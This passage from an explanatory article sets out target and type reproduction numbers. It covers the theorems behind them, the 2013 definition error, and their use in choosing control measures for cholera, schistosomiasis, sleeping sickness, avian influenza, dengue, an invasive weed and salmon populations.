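*Dynamic shift in the dominant transmission route of clade Ib monkeypox virus* uses a matrix of this kind. It classifies mpox cases by age and by whether they caught the virus through sexual or nonsexual contact, because how people were infected affects how they pass the virus on. A measure against sexual transmission then reduces whole rows of the matrix. Types can also be stages of illness. *Approximating reproduction numbers* (2023) describes a "state reproduction number" that can focus on a single stage,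 such as the symptomatic phase.

### The threshold, the cut and the order of targets

Shuai and colleagues proved three results about T_S, assuming that infection in any type can eventually reach every other type and that the existence condition holds.

- T_S is above, equal to or below 1 exactly when R0 is.
- Dividing every targeted entry by T_S brings the growth factor to exactly 1. A cut of more than 1 − 1/T_S in the targeted entries therefore stops the spread.
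- If R0 is above 1 and one target contains all the entries of another and more, the larger target has the smaller T_S and needs the smaller cut.

In *A general theory for target reproduction numbers*, Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche extend the definition to parts of entries and give a short proof of the second result. Let B be K − K_S. There is a row vector x, with no negative entries, for which xK_S(I − B)⁻¹ = T_S x. Multiplying both sides on the right by I − B and rearranging gives x(B + K_S/T_S) = x. The matrix in brackets is K with its targeted entries divided by T_S, so 1 is an eigenvalue of this reduced matrix. Assuming infection can reach every type, only the largest eigenvalue can have an eigenvector without negative entries, so the growth factor is 1.

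The other two results follow from this. If T_S is above 1, dividing the targeted entries of K by it lowers them and brings the growth factor down to 1, so R0 must have been above 1. The ordering holds because if a cut to the entries in a small target brings the growth factor to 1, making the same cut to additional entries brings it below 1. The larger target therefore needs a smaller cut.

The table compares targets in the example matrix.

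| Routes that control reaches | Entries | Growth factor if control blocks them completely | T_S | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All four | 0 | 1.63 | 38.5% |
| All routes into or out of type 1 | k11, k12, k21 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 42.8% |
| All routes into type 1 | k11, k12 | 0.50 | 2.16 | 53.7% |
| Routes within each type | k11, k22 | 0.69 | 2.87 | 65.1% |
| Within type 1 only | k11 | 0.99 | 30 | 96.7% |
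| Between the types | k12, k21 | 1.20 | Does not exist | No cut is enough |
| Within type 2 only | k22 | 1.52 | Does not exist | No cut is enough |

Because k11 is 1.2, type 1 can sustain the infection by itself, so every target that works includes k11. Even a complete ban on contact between the types would not stop the spread.

The ordering theorem applies only when one target contains the other. The set of all four entries contains the set k11, k12 and k21, which contains the set k11 and k12, and k11 alone is part of every other target that works. But "routes within each type" and "all routes into type 1" overlap only in k11, so the theorem does not rank them. Their T_S values do rank them, although the measure with the lower percentage may still cost more, because the cuts of 65.1% and 53.7% apply to different kinds of transmission.

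Control in the second line of the table cuts each of the three entries once, as it might if type-1 hosts had less contact with everyone. Combining S-control and I-control of type 1 instead cuts k11 twice, which is why cuts of 32% each were enough in the previous section.

A narrower target can require a much larger cut in transmission, even if it still works. In the first invented possum example, a 9% cut in all transmission to possums in patch 1 was enough to eliminate the infection from both patches. If the control team could reduce only adult-to-adult transmission in patch 1, it would need a 36% cut.

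Reducing transmission between types can stop the spread if no type sustains the infection alone. With k11 at 0.8 instead of 1.2, T12 and T21 are both 0.48/(0.2 × 0.5) = 4.8, so a 79% cut in either direction would be enough. A measure that reduces both directions equally needs to cut each by only 54%, because each round trip between the types passes through both cuts and T_S is therefore the square root of 4.8.

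With two types, T_12 and T_21 are always equal, because any closed path uses the two directions equally often. Shuai and colleagues prove that with three or more types, T_ij equals T_ji if every cycle has the same weight in both directions. Otherwise they can differ.

### The error in the 2013 definition

The formula for T_S given above comes from an erratum that Shuai and colleagues published in 2015. They found that the original definition was wrong for some targets after James Watmough and John Moon asked about it.

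The 2013 definition used P_S1 K P_S2 in place of K_S. The projection matrix P_S1 keeps every row of K that contains a targeted entry and sets the other rows to zero, and the projection matrix P_S2 does the same for columns. The product includes every entry where the kept rows and columns cross, even entries that the control measure does not affect.

If the target consists of the two diagonal entries, k11 and k22, the projections keep all of K because the entries lie in different rows and columns. The formula then gives R0, which is 1.63 in the example and implies a cut of 38.5%. Cutting only k11 and k22 by that amount would still leave a growth factor of 1.25. The correct T_S is 2.87, and the required cut is 65.1%.

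The original definition works if all the targeted entries are in one row or one column, or if the target consists of complete rows or complete columns. The error therefore does not affect the type-reproduction number or any T_ij. (The erratum lists the whole of column 1 as a target for which the old definition fails, but this appears to be a slip, since by the erratum's own rule it works there.)

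The error does affect travel restrictions, which reduce only the off-diagonal entries of K. In an example with three groups, each case causes 0.8 cases in its own group and 0.2 in each of the others. The correct T_S is 2, so the restrictions must halve transmission between groups. R0 is 1.2, so the old definition would imply that a 17% cut is enough, but that would leave a growth factor of 1.13. If each case caused more than one other case within its own group, no travel restriction could stop the spread.

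Most of the formulas for particular targets in the 2013 paper were right, because Shuai and colleagues had derived them from the correct matrix. But the formula for the two diagonal entries had a misprint. It should read

T_S = [k11 + k22 + √((k11 − k22)² + 4k11k12k21k22)] / [2(1 − k12k21)],

and the original left out the 4. In the example, the misprinted version gives 2.48 and a cut of 60%, which would leave cases growing by about 5% per generation. A reader of the 2013 paper could therefore have got 38.5% from the definition or 60% from the worked formula, when the answer is 65.1%.

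### Cholera and its two routes

People catch cholera from each other and from water that infected people have contaminated. Shuai and colleagues treat people as type 1 and the water as type 2. In their matrix, k11 is transmission from person to person, k12 is infection from the water, k21 is the shedding of bacteria into the water, and k22 is the growth of bacteria already in it. Different control measures reduce different entries.

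| Measure | Entries | T_S | Can work alone only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | k11, k12 | k11 + k12k21/(1 − k22) | k22 < 1 |
| Hygienic disposal of faeces | k21 | k12k21/[(1 − k11)(1 − k22)] | k11 < 1 and k22 < 1 |
| Clean drinking water and food hygiene | k12 | The same | The same |
| Isolation of patients | k11 | k11(1 − k22)/(1 − k22 − k12k21) | k22 + k12k21 < 1 |
| Slowing bacterial growth in the water | k22 | k22(1 − k11)/(1 − k11 − k12k21) | k11 + k12k21 < 1 |

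Safe disposal of faeces and provision of clean water must cut transmission by the same percentage when used alone, because the infection has to pass through both steps, from people to water and from water to people. Neither measure is enough by itself if the infection can spread from person to person without the water.

Controlling only one route would not have stopped the 2006 outbreak in Angola. Using published estimates for that outbreak and assuming no bacterial growth in the water, van den Driessche calculates that each case caused 1.05 others by direct contact and 4.84 through the water. Both numbers exceed 1, so either route could sustain the outbreak alone. The direct figure is so close to 1 that the true value could be below it, but this would make little practical difference. If it were 0.95, clean water could in theory stop the spread, but only by preventing 99% of infections from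 the water.

Vaccination reduces transmission by both routes, so its T_S is 1.05 + 4.84 = 5.89, and stopping the outbreak requires cutting both by 83%. Van den Driessche describes the vaccines available in 2017 as only 50–60% effective, and for a short time. Suppose everyone received a vaccine that was 60% effective. Each case would then cause, on average, 0.42 new cases by direct contact and 1.94 through the water. Direct contact alone could no longer sustain the outbreak, but clean water would still have to cut the remaining transmission through the water by 70% to stop it.

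Sensitivity analysis, a common way to rank control measures, would not reveal that both routes need control, because it measures only the effect of small changes. It gives each quantity an index, the percentage change in R0 when that quantity changes by 1%. In the Angolan figures, the index is 0.82 for transmission through the water and 0.18 for direct transmission. *Threshold Dynamics and Integrated Control of Cholera Transmission with Sanitation and Vaccination* (2025) ranks measures in this way and shows that each route's index equals its share of R0. The ranking correctly puts the water first, but it could lead an agency to neglect direct transmission, which is enough to keep the outbreak going despite its small index.

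R0 depends on how the model treats the water. If shedding into the water counts as part of a person's infectiousness, R0 in the Angolan example is 5.89. If the water counts as a separate type, an infection that passes through it takes two generations to reach another person, and R0 falls to 2.79. The T_S for vaccination is 5.89 in both versions. Only the second version has separate entries for shedding and for infection from the water, so it is the one to use for measures that target either step.

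### Communities that share a water source

In October 2010, contamination of the Artibonite River, a water source for the villages along it, set off a cholera outbreak in Haiti. By February 2014 the country had reported 699,197 cases and 8,549 deaths. Shuai and van den Driessche studied what control in one community can achieve when shared water can bring the infection back from other communities (*Modelling and control of cholera on networks with a common water source*, 2015). Their model could also describe baris in Bangladesh, groups of related households that often use the same water source.

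The communities infect each other only through the water, so the network is a star with the water at its centre. For community j, let a_j be the number of cases that one case causes there by direct contact, and w_j the number it causes there through the water. Using the cycle formulas of Moon and colleagues, Shuai and van den Driessche find that vaccination in community j alone has the type-reproduction number

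T_j = a_j + w_j/(1 − L_j),

where L_j is the sum of w_k/(1 − a_k) over all the other communities. L_j measures how well the infection can sustain itself through the water without community j. If L_j is 1 or more, control in community j alone cannot stop the spread.

The next table applies their formulas to invented communities that are all alike, with a = 0.4 and w = 0.24.

| Measure | Cut needed with three communities | Cut needed with four communities |
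|---|---|---|
| Vaccination in every community | 11% | 26% |
| Treatment of the shared water | 17% | 38% |
| Vaccination in one community | 38% | No cut is enough |
| Clean water or sanitation in one community | 50% | No cut is enough |
| Isolation of patients in one community | No cut is enough | No cut is enough |

Adding a fourth community raises L_j from 0.8 to 1.2. A programme in one village that could have eliminated cholera from all three communities can no longer do so, even though nothing in that village has changed. Treating the shared water still works because no community can sustain the infection by direct contact alone.

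Shuai and van den Driessche also prove that the threshold in this model holds for outbreaks of any size. If T is 1 or less, cholera dies out in every community, and if T is above 1, cholera settles at a single endemic level. One assumption of the proof is that infections rise no faster than in proportion to the number of cases and the amount of bacteria in the water. This assumption rules out the mechanisms by which some other infections persist when R0 is below 1.

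When communities also infect each other directly, the cut needed to stop spread may differ between clean water and sanitation. Shuai and colleagues give the formulas for two groups that share a water source. In an invented example, each case directly infects 0.4 people in its own group, and each group-1 case also directly infects 0.4 people in group 2, but group-2 cases don't directly infect group 1. Each case in either group also leads to 0.3 infections in each group through the water. To stop spread, clean water for group 1 must cut that group's infections from the water by 40%, while sanitation in group 1 must cut its shedding by 67%.

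The difference arises because sanitation does not stop people in group 1 from infecting people in group 2, who then contaminate the shared source. Clean water prevents some of the cases in group 1, along with the infections those cases would have caused in group 2.

### Bluetongue in sheep and cattle

Midges transmit bluetongue, a viral disease of ruminants. In the model Shuai and colleagues use, midges are type 1, sheep type 2 and cattle type 3. Sheep and cattle do not infect each other directly, so the only non-zero entries are k12 and k13, for infection of midges by sheep and cattle, and k21 and k31, for infection of sheep and cattle by midges.

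Vaccinating sheep reduces k21. Because this is the only route into sheep, the target reproduction number T21 is the same as the type-reproduction number for sheep:

T21 = k12k21/(1 − k13k31).

A measure that prevents infected sheep from passing the virus to midges reduces k12 and has the same target reproduction number. Keeping midges away from sheep reduces both entries, and T_S is then the square root of that number.

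Suppose k12k21 is 1.5 and k13k31 is 0.5. To stop the spread, vaccinating sheep must prevent 67% of their infections, while a measure that cuts transmission in both directions between sheep and midges must reduce each by only 42%. Both measures fail if k13k31 is 1 or more, because midges and cattle can then sustain the virus without sheep. In the example, controlling cattle alone would fail because midges and sheep can sustain the virus without cattle. Reducing infection of midges by both hosts could still work in either case, because every chain of infection passes through midges. In the example, this would require a 50% cut.

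## What studies of real multi-host diseases found when they asked which host to control

Most of the matrices so far contained invented numbers. For a real infection, researchers can count infected hosts but can rarely see which host infected which, so they have to infer the entries of K. They often start from an infection that has been present for so long that its prevalence, the fraction of each host type that is infected, no longer changes. Each type then gains new cases as fast as it loses old ones. If y_j is the number of new type-j cases per month, p_i is the prevalence in type i, and recovered hosts can catch the infection again, then

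y_i = (1 − p_i)(k_i1y_1 + k_i2y_2 + …).

The factor 1 − p_i allows for hosts that are already infected. Each type gives one equation, so five types give five equations for 25 unknown entries. Researchers have to supply the missing information from other data or from assumptions, and their advice on control depends on which data or assumptions they use.

### Schistosomiasis in China

*Schistosoma japonicum* is a parasitic worm that infects people and many other mammals. Infected mammals pass eggs in their faeces, and the parasite develops in freshwater snails, which then release a form that infects mammals. Rudge, Webster and colleagues studied three marshland and three hill villages in Anhui province (*Identifying host species driving transmission of schistosomiasis japonica, a multihost parasite system*, 2013). They used surveys of snails, people and animals, mostly from 2006, and corrected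 the results for errors in the diagnostic tests.

Rudge and colleagues' model has seven host types: humans, cattle, water buffalo, goats, dogs, cats and rodents. Its reproduction numbers count the mammals that one infected mammal infects through snails, so snails are not a separate type. The surveys could not show how easily the parasite crosses from one mammal species to another, so the model lets a snail infected by one species be anywhere from 1% to 100% as likely to infect another species as to infect the same one. Repeating the calculation across this range and the ranges of the other uncertain quantities gave the 95% intervals below.

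| Hosts in the model | Growth factor, marshland | Growth factor, hills |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.1 (1.6–3.3) | 1.6 (1.3–2.9) |
| Humans alone | 0.0 (0.0–0.1) | 0.1 (0.0–0.7) |
| Cattle and buffalo alone | 2.1 (1.6–3.3) | 0.0 (0.0–0.4) |
| Rodents alone | 0.0 (0.0–0.4) | 1.5 (0.9–2.9) |
| All except humans | 2.1 (1.6–3.3) | 1.5 (1.1–2.9) |
| All except cattle and buffalo | 0.1 (0.0–0.5) | 1.6 (1.2–2.9) |
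| All except rodents | 2.1 (1.6–3.3) | 0.3 (0.0–0.9) |

In the marshland, controlling cattle and buffalo alone is enough to stop the parasite's spread. The growth factor without them is far below 1, so the existence condition holds. Rudge and colleagues estimate that transmission from these animals to snails must fall by 55% (43–72%), equivalent to a type-reproduction number of about 2.2. The result is less certain for single villages, because in two of the three the interval for the growth factor without cattle and buffalo reaches 1.1 and 1.3, so other animals might sustain the parasite there.

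The vaccines then under study roughly halved the number of eggs that infected buffalo excreted. At 95% coverage, such a vaccine would cut transmission from cattle and buffalo by 47.5%, less than the central estimate of the required cut, 55%. In the simulations, about 20% of cattle and goats were still infected after 20 years. Removing animals as well as vaccinating could make up the difference. About one in seven would have to be removed if the required cut is 55%, and almost half if it is 72%.

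Treating only people, however thoroughly, cannot stop the spread in either area, because the other hosts sustain the parasite without them. In both areas, the interval for the growth factor without humans lies entirely above 1. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of a reservoir that prevents control of one host type from stopping the spread.

In the hills, controlling rodents alone could work in principle, but the estimated reduction needed in their numbers ranges from 23% to 85%. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many rodents there were or how many eggs they excreted. Rodents also breed quickly and are hard to trap or poison. Rudge and colleagues suggest that programmes in such areas may have to concentrate on preventing human infections through health education and snail control.

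The low figures for humans do not mean that treatment of people can stop, because the surveys took place while people were receiving regular treatment and K describes transmission under those conditions. Rudge and colleagues think that without treatment, humans alone could probably sustain the parasite. If a programme moved its whole budget from people to cattle, the entries for humans in K would rise and the 55% estimate would no longer apply.

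### Sleeping sickness in Cameroon

Gambiense sleeping sickness is caused by a parasite that tsetse flies carry between hosts. Many experts regard it as a human infection, and control programmes have mainly sought out and treated infected people. In *Identifying Transmission Cycles at the Human-Animal Interface*, Funk, Nishiura and colleagues (2013) asked whether animals help to sustain it in Bipindi, Cameroon. Surveys between 1998 and 2004 had found the parasite in 44 of 3,641 people, and in three domestic and eight wild animal species. Some samples were tiny; for example, one of only five mangabeys was infected.

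Data on the blood in flies' stomachs showed how often flies bit each species, which was the information missing from the equations. If flies otherwise choose hosts at random, a species' share of the infections in flies is proportional to its prevalence multiplied by its share of bites. Dividing this share by the uninfected fraction of the species and by the uninfected fraction of flies gives the species' contribution to the square of R0. R0 is squared because flies and hosts count as separate generations.

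Funk and colleagues estimated R0 at 1.1 (1.0–1.3). They estimated that it would be 0.5 (0.2–0.7) with only flies and humans, 0.5 (0.3–0.8) with only flies and domestic animals, and 0.8 (0.6–1.2) with only flies and wild animals. With flies and all the animals but no humans, it would be 1.0 (0.8–1.3).

From these numbers they conclude that humans could not sustain the parasite without animals, and suggest that targeting human cases alone would not be enough. The second conclusion does not follow from the first. Controlling humans alone fails only if animals can sustain the parasite without humans, and the probability of that was 46% in the main analysis. If h is the R0 for flies with humans and a is the R0 for flies with animals, the type-reproduction number for humans is h²/(1 − a²). The next table applies this formula with h fixed at 0.5 and values of a well within the reported interval.

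| R0 with flies and animals only (a) | R0 with all hosts | Cut needed in transmission through humans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.03 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 1.07 | 61% |
| 0.98 | 1.10 | 84% |
| 1.00 | 1.12 | No cut is enough |

The method tends to give results near the threshold of 1 when prevalence is low. The species' shares of fly infections add up to 1, and the method divides them by uninfected fractions that are also close to 1. This changes the shares little, so R0 comes out only slightly above 1. If humans account for a small share of transmission, the figure for animals alone must also be close to 1, and small changes in the assumptions can move it across the threshold.

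When Funk and colleagues allowed for each species' habitat, the probability that animals alone could sustain the parasite rose to 97%. When they assumed instead that only people in the two worst-affected villages were at risk and that screening had missed 10% of cases, it fell to 13%. The same field data can therefore support opposite advice on whether to treat only people.

Fly control avoids the problem because every chain of infection passes through a fly. The type-reproduction number for flies equals R0 squared and is about 1.2, so a 17% cut in transmission to flies would be enough to stop the spread. At the upper end of the interval for R0, the required cut is 41%. Funk and colleagues also consider the disease controllable, especially with sustained fly control.

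### Influenza in waterfowl

Nishiura, Hoye and colleagues (2009), in *How to find natural reservoir hosts from endemic prevalence*, had less information about contact between hosts. They used 71,859 samples collected worldwide from 47 waterbird species and grouped the waterfowl and waders into five types: mallards, other dabbling ducks, diving ducks, geese and swans, and waders. About 10% of dabbling ducks, including mallards, carried influenza A virus, compared with 1.6% of diving ducks.

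A species with few infected birds can be important if each bird stays infectious for a long time and often meets other species, so high prevalence alone does not make mallards a reservoir. Nishiura and colleagues had no data on contacts, so they tried four patterns of transmission between the types of bird, each with only five unknown numbers. In one, called separable mixing, the mix of types that a bird infects does not depend on its own type. The other three assume more transmission among mallards than between mallards and other birds, and in the last, different types rarely infect each other.

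| Assumed pattern | R0 | Mallards alone | All except mallards | All except dabbling ducks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable mixing | 1.13 | 0.96 (0.91–1.02) | 0.17 (0.14–0.22) | 0.02 (0.01–0.04) |
| Transmission highest among types with high prevalence | 1.14 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 0.41 (0.36–0.49) | 0.14 (0.10–0.19) |
| Intermediate | 1.14 | 1.11 (1.05–1.16) | 0.90 (0.82–1.04) | 0.35 (0.19–0.93) |
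| Transmission mostly within types | 1.14 | 1.13 (1.07–1.18) | 0.98 (0.89–1.26) | 0.65 (0.21–1.24) |

All four patterns fitted the data equally well and gave almost the same R0, because prevalence largely determines R0 in this model. If 10% of birds are infected in the steady state, each case causes one new case while 90% of birds are uninfected, so it would cause about 1.11 new cases if all birds were uninfected. But the growth factor without mallards, which determines whether controlling mallards could work, ranges from 0.17 to 0.98. More samples of the same kind would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which pattern is right.

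Under separable mixing, the type-reproduction number for mallards is 0.96/(1 − 0.17), or 1.16, so cutting transmission to mallards by 14% would stop the spread. If transmission occurs mostly within types, the interval for the other birds' reproduction number extends to 1.26. Because this is above 1, even stopping all transmission to mallards might not be enough.

Nishiura and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the results justify surveillance aimed at dabbling ducks. They also assume that recovered birds have no immunity. If birds do gain some immunity, fewer can catch the virus than the prevalence suggests, and the true R0 is higher than they estimate. *The Role of Migration in Maintaining the Transmission of Avian Influenza*, which models several species at several sites between East Asia and Australia, suggests that the virus can sustain itself only in the Northern Hemisphere. A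 control programme might therefore need to define host types by place as well as species.

### COVID-19 and contaminated surfaces

Researchers can also estimate K from the growth of a new outbreak. *Understanding the Role of Environmental Transmission on COVID-19 Herd Immunity* treats people as one type and virus on surfaces as another. It fits a transmission rate for each route to 40 days of early case counts from three countries. The required immunity below is 1 − 1/T, where T is the type-reproduction number for people.

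| Country | Cases caused directly | Cases caused through surfaces | T for people | Immunity needed | Immunity needed if surfaces transmit nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1.24 | 0.20 | 1.44 | 31% | 19% |
| Bangladesh | 1.15 | 0.41 | 1.56 | 36% | 13% |
| United States | 1.54 | 0.63 | 2.17 | 54% | 35% |

On these estimates, cleaning surfaces could not have stopped the spread in any of the three countries, because the reproduction number for direct transmission exceeds 1 in each. Vaccinating people could have stopped it, because virus on surfaces does not multiply and so cannot be a reservoir.

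The split between the routes is much less certain than the table suggests, and the paper gives no intervals for the reproduction numbers. Once an outbreak grows at a steady rate, the case counts determine only that rate, which many combinations of the two routes can produce. Only a short delay distinguishes the routes, because the model assumes that virus survives on surfaces for one day on average. The paper varies each fitted rate by up to 5% and finds a single best fit, but this check does not cover errors in the assumed survival time or changes in testing during those 40 days.

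*Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* specifies that the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/T, applies only to people who are permanently immune or fully isolated when the epidemic starts. The COVID-19 paper warns that the required immunity can rise if transmission increases, and that people can become susceptible again as immunity wanes.

### Dengue in Guangdong

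During the 2014 dengue outbreak in Guangdong, China, the authorities killed mosquitoes every Friday afternoon and also treated and isolated patients. *Modelling weekly vector control against Dengue in the Guangdong Province of China* (2016) fits a model to the cumulative number of infections. It estimates R0 at 1.74 (1.44–2.04) and the reproduction number with control at 0.17. It also estimates that the authorities killed 20%, 30%, 62% and 56% of mosquitoes on four successive Fridays in October.

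The required cut in mosquito transmission depends on how R0 counts generations. If the Guangdong estimate treats mosquitoes and people as separate generations, as in the earlier mosquito example, T is the square of R0, or 3.0, and the cut is 67%. If it counts from person to person, T is 1.74 and the cut is 43%. The weekly kill rates cannot be compared directly with either percentage, because mosquito numbers can recover between Fridays.

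The reproduction number of 0.17 is for both measures together, so it does not show that mosquito control alone would have worked. In the simulations, skipping one Friday significantly increased total infections, even though the reproduction number stayed below 1.

### Evidence from control programmes

None of these five studies set a threshold in advance and then tested it against a later control programme. The Guangdong study comes closest to observing the effect of control, but it estimated that effect from the same outbreak it was explaining. *Community Involvement in Dengue Outbreak Control* provides separate evidence that the measures reduced mosquito breeding in Guangzhou, the provincial capital. The Breteau index, the number of water containers with mosquito larvae per 100 houses, fell from an average of 10.9 before the intervention to 2.1 afterwards. Dengue in the city is seasonal,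 with most cases between June and November, so part of the decline in cases might have happened anyway.

The evidence that the choice of host was right is better for schistosomiasis. *Transmission of Schistosoma japonicum in Marshland and Hilly Regions of China* cites a village trial that compared treating people and bovines with treating only people, and confirmed that bovines were the main reservoir in the lake and marshland regions. *Transmission Dynamics of Schistosoma japonicum in the Lakes and Marshlands of China* (Gray, Williams and colleagues, 2008) cites a drug intervention around Poyang Lake from 1998 to 2003 as proof of concept that water buffalo are major reservoirs of human infection. The review *Integrating genomic and epidemiologic data to accelerate progress toward schistosomiasis elimination* reports that human cases in the region declined both where programmes treated bovines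 and where farm machinery replaced them.

These results support the advice to control bovines, but they don't test the 55% estimate, because a 30% cut would also reduce human cases while leaving the parasite in circulation. To test the threshold, researchers would have to compare places with cuts above and below it and follow all host species long enough to see where the parasite disappeared. Farmers in the Anhui marshland had already given up their bovines by the time Rudge and colleagues published. The researchers' model predicts that prevalence in every other mammal species there will fall below 1% within 10 to 20 years, and surveys of goats, rodents and people could check this.

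National figures are consistent with their results but cannot separate the effects of different measures, because China treated people and bovines, killed snails and improved sanitation over the same decades. *Meta-analyses of Schistosoma japonicum infections in wild rodents across China over time* cites 2017 surveillance that found infection in 0.002% of people and in no bovines. It warns that infection in wild rodents could still threaten China's 2030 elimination target. This warning fits the estimates for the hills.

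Without tests of this kind, the thresholds are best used as planning estimates, because an estimated matrix may be wrong and control may change entries that the calculation holds fixed. Neither problem affects the theorem that T and R0 cross 1 together. Some conclusions can hold despite large errors. Even at the lower end of the interval, transmission among the other hosts in the marshland would have to be at least 38% lower than estimated for treating people alone to succeed. In the hills, 9% lower would be enough at the lower end of the interval.

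Some models are based on even less evidence. *Transmission models of Mycobacterium ulcerans*, a 2025 review of models of the bacterium that causes Buruli ulcer, found that two of the three models with possums and mosquitoes gave implausibly high values of R0. The studies that looked for the best combination of controls used no data, and they all found that more controls meant less disease, which is little help to an agency that must choose one host.

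Programmes against sleeping sickness provide a more direct check of the existence condition, because many of them have targeted only people. When human cases become rare, the parasite should persist in animals if they can sustain it on their own and fade if they cannot. *Tsetse Flies (Glossina) as Vectors of Human African Trypanosomiasis* reports that treating only people has eliminated transmission locally. The island of Bioko in Equatorial Guinea appeared to be one such success, but Funk and colleagues note that researchers later found the parasite in flies there. *Do Cryptic Reservoirs Threaten Gambiense-Sleeping Sickness Elimination?* suggests that animals may matter more in some areas than in others. If so, success in one place would not show that treating only people is enough elsewhere.

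*Prevalence of blood and skin trypanosomes in domestic and wild fauna* later reported the parasite in 7.6% of animals in Bipindi and in Campo, another affected area of southern Cameroon, although there were few human cases. This would be expected if animals can sustain the infection on their own. But the genetic test may also have detected other parasites, and a single survey cannot show whether infection in the animals was stable or slowly dying out.

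## The general theory of 2019 and the assumptions behind these numbers

The proofs about T_S assume that no entry of K is negative and that infection in any type can eventually reach every other type. The proofs still hold if the entries count something other than infections, so in 2019 Lewis and colleagues applied the formula to any population that such a matrix describes, including weeds and fish.

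In the 2019 version of the formula, C replaces K_S as the part of the matrix that control changes, and B is the rest. A single entry can be split between B and C. In an animal population, for example, one entry may combine young animals that survive but stay in the youngest stage with newborns that enter it. A measure against breeding reduces only the newborns, so they belong to C and the surviving young to B.

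Ecologists usually use a matrix that gives the number of individuals in each life stage next year for each individual alive this year. Two of their standard measures are target reproduction numbers. If control reduces every entry in the matrix, the target reproduction number is the population's yearly growth factor. If control reduces only births, it is the average number of offspring an individual has in its lifetime, which ecologists also call R0. In a growing population, R0 is larger than the yearly growth factor because births are only part of the matrix.

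The theory also explains why R0 for the Angolan cholera outbreak was 2.79 when the model treated water as a separate type and 5.89 when it did not. Lewis and colleagues prove that if one version of a model counts fewer events as new infections than another, its R0 is a target reproduction number for the other version's matrix. Both values are correct, but they measure the reduction needed in different quantities.

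### Controlling a weed at least cost

Scentless chamomile is an invasive weed of North American farmland. Its life cycle has three stages: seeds in the ground, rosettes (young plants that have not flowered) and flowering plants.

| | From one seed in the ground | From one rosette | From one flowering plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds in the ground next year | a11 | 0 | a13 |
| Rosettes next year | a21 | 0 | a23 |
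| Flowering plants next year | a31 | a32 | a33 |

Two insects attack it. A seed weevil reduces seed production, which is the whole of the last column, and a gall midge reduces growth, which is a21, a31 and a32. Suppose the weevil divides its entries by τ and the midge divides its entries by σ. The population then holds steady when

τ = a33 + [a23a32 + a13a31/(1 − a11)]/σ + [a13a21a32/(1 − a11)]/σ².

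The sum covers the routes from one flowering plant to the next. In the first term, a seed becomes a flowering plant within a year. The second term includes one growth step that the midge can affect, and the third includes two, from seed to rosette and from rosette to flower. The factor 1/(1 − a11) allows for seeds that stay in the ground for several years.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate the equation by setting all three coefficients to 1, which gives τ = 1 + 1/σ + 1/σ². Without the midge, σ is 1 and τ must be 3, which means a 67% cut in seed production. Without the weevil, τ is 1, and no value of σ satisfies the equation. The existence condition fails because each flowering plant already replaces itself by the first route, which the midge does not affect.

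The midge can still make control cheaper. If the costs are τ − 1 for the weevil and σ − 1 for the midge, using the weevil alone costs 2. The cheapest combination, σ = 1.52 and τ = 2.09 (the paper prints 2.08), costs 1.61. It requires seed production to fall by only 52% and growth by 34%. The saving depends on the assumed costs, which make raising a cut from 50% to 67% as expensive as achieving the first 50%.

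The real weed is harder to control. Lewis (2022), in *An Introduction to Discrete-time Structured Population Models*, reports that a plant can produce up to 256,000 seeds. Using field data from Alberta, Lewis concludes that reducing growth alone cannot control the weed. Reducing seed production could, alone or in combination with reducing growth, but the two insects are not effective enough to control the weed.

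The same reasoning about cost applies to vaccines. Lewis and colleagues consider two groups, neither of which can sustain the infection alone. If k12k21 is larger than k11k22, so that infection passes mainly between the groups, it is always cheapest to vaccinate just one group. If k11k22 is larger, it can be cheaper to vaccinate both, provided the costs are similar.

The next table compares four pairs of identical groups, all with an R0 of 1.1. Lewis and colleagues use the middle two pairs, and the first and last are invented. Stopping spread by vaccinating both groups equally requires 9.1% coverage in each, which takes as many doses as 18.2% coverage of one group.

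| Cases caused within own group | Cases caused in the other group | Coverage needed if only one group is vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 18.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 18.4% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 23.1% |

In the two published examples, the choice hardly matters if a dose costs the same in both groups. It matters more in the last line, where concentrating on one group takes 27% more doses because little of the benefit reaches the other. For the third line, the paper gives a type-reproduction number of 1.11, but its own formula gives 1.225.

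### Targets that have to rise

For an endangered species, the aim is to raise the growth factor to 1. The formula is the same, but the target reproduction number is below 1, so dividing by it makes the targeted entries larger.

Lewis and colleagues apply this to salmonids, the family that includes salmon and trout. In an invented example, each adult lays eggs each year that eventually yield 0.6 new adults, and 25% of adults survive from one year to the next. An adult then lives through 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.33 breeding seasons on average and leaves 0.8 new adults, so R0 is 0.8 and the population is shrinking.

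Dividing by 0.8 means an increase of 25%, so any one of eggs per adult, hatching rate or fry survival would have to rise by that much. A narrower target again needs a larger change. If managers can only reduce the harvest of adults, the target reproduction number is 0.25/(1 − 0.6) = 0.625, so adult survival has to rise by 60%, from 25% to 40%.

The existence condition never fails in a shrinking population, because what is left after removing the target must shrink as well. But survival and hatching rates cannot exceed 100%, which also limits how much they can be increased. If 90% of eggs already hatched, a 25% increase would be impossible, even though the formula would still give a number.

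### Continuous types, stages of illness and space

Age and location vary continuously, so dividing hosts into a few types is often a simplification. With continuous types, a function of two variables replaces the table K, and integrals replace the sums over types. The formula for T otherwise stays the same. *Topological Properties of the Effective Reproduction Number in an Heterogeneous SIS Model* (2025) studies targeted vaccination in a model with continuous types. Mathematicians have also defined T for environments that change over time, for example with the seasons.

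These integrals can rarely be solved exactly. *Approximating reproduction numbers* approximates the age pattern in each group with a polynomial through its values at N chosen ages. With d groups, this gives an eigenvalue problem for a matrix with dN rows, which standard software can solve. If the rates vary smoothly with age, the error can shrink very quickly as N increases. The user decides which inflows count as births, so the same program can calculate R0, T or a state reproduction number.

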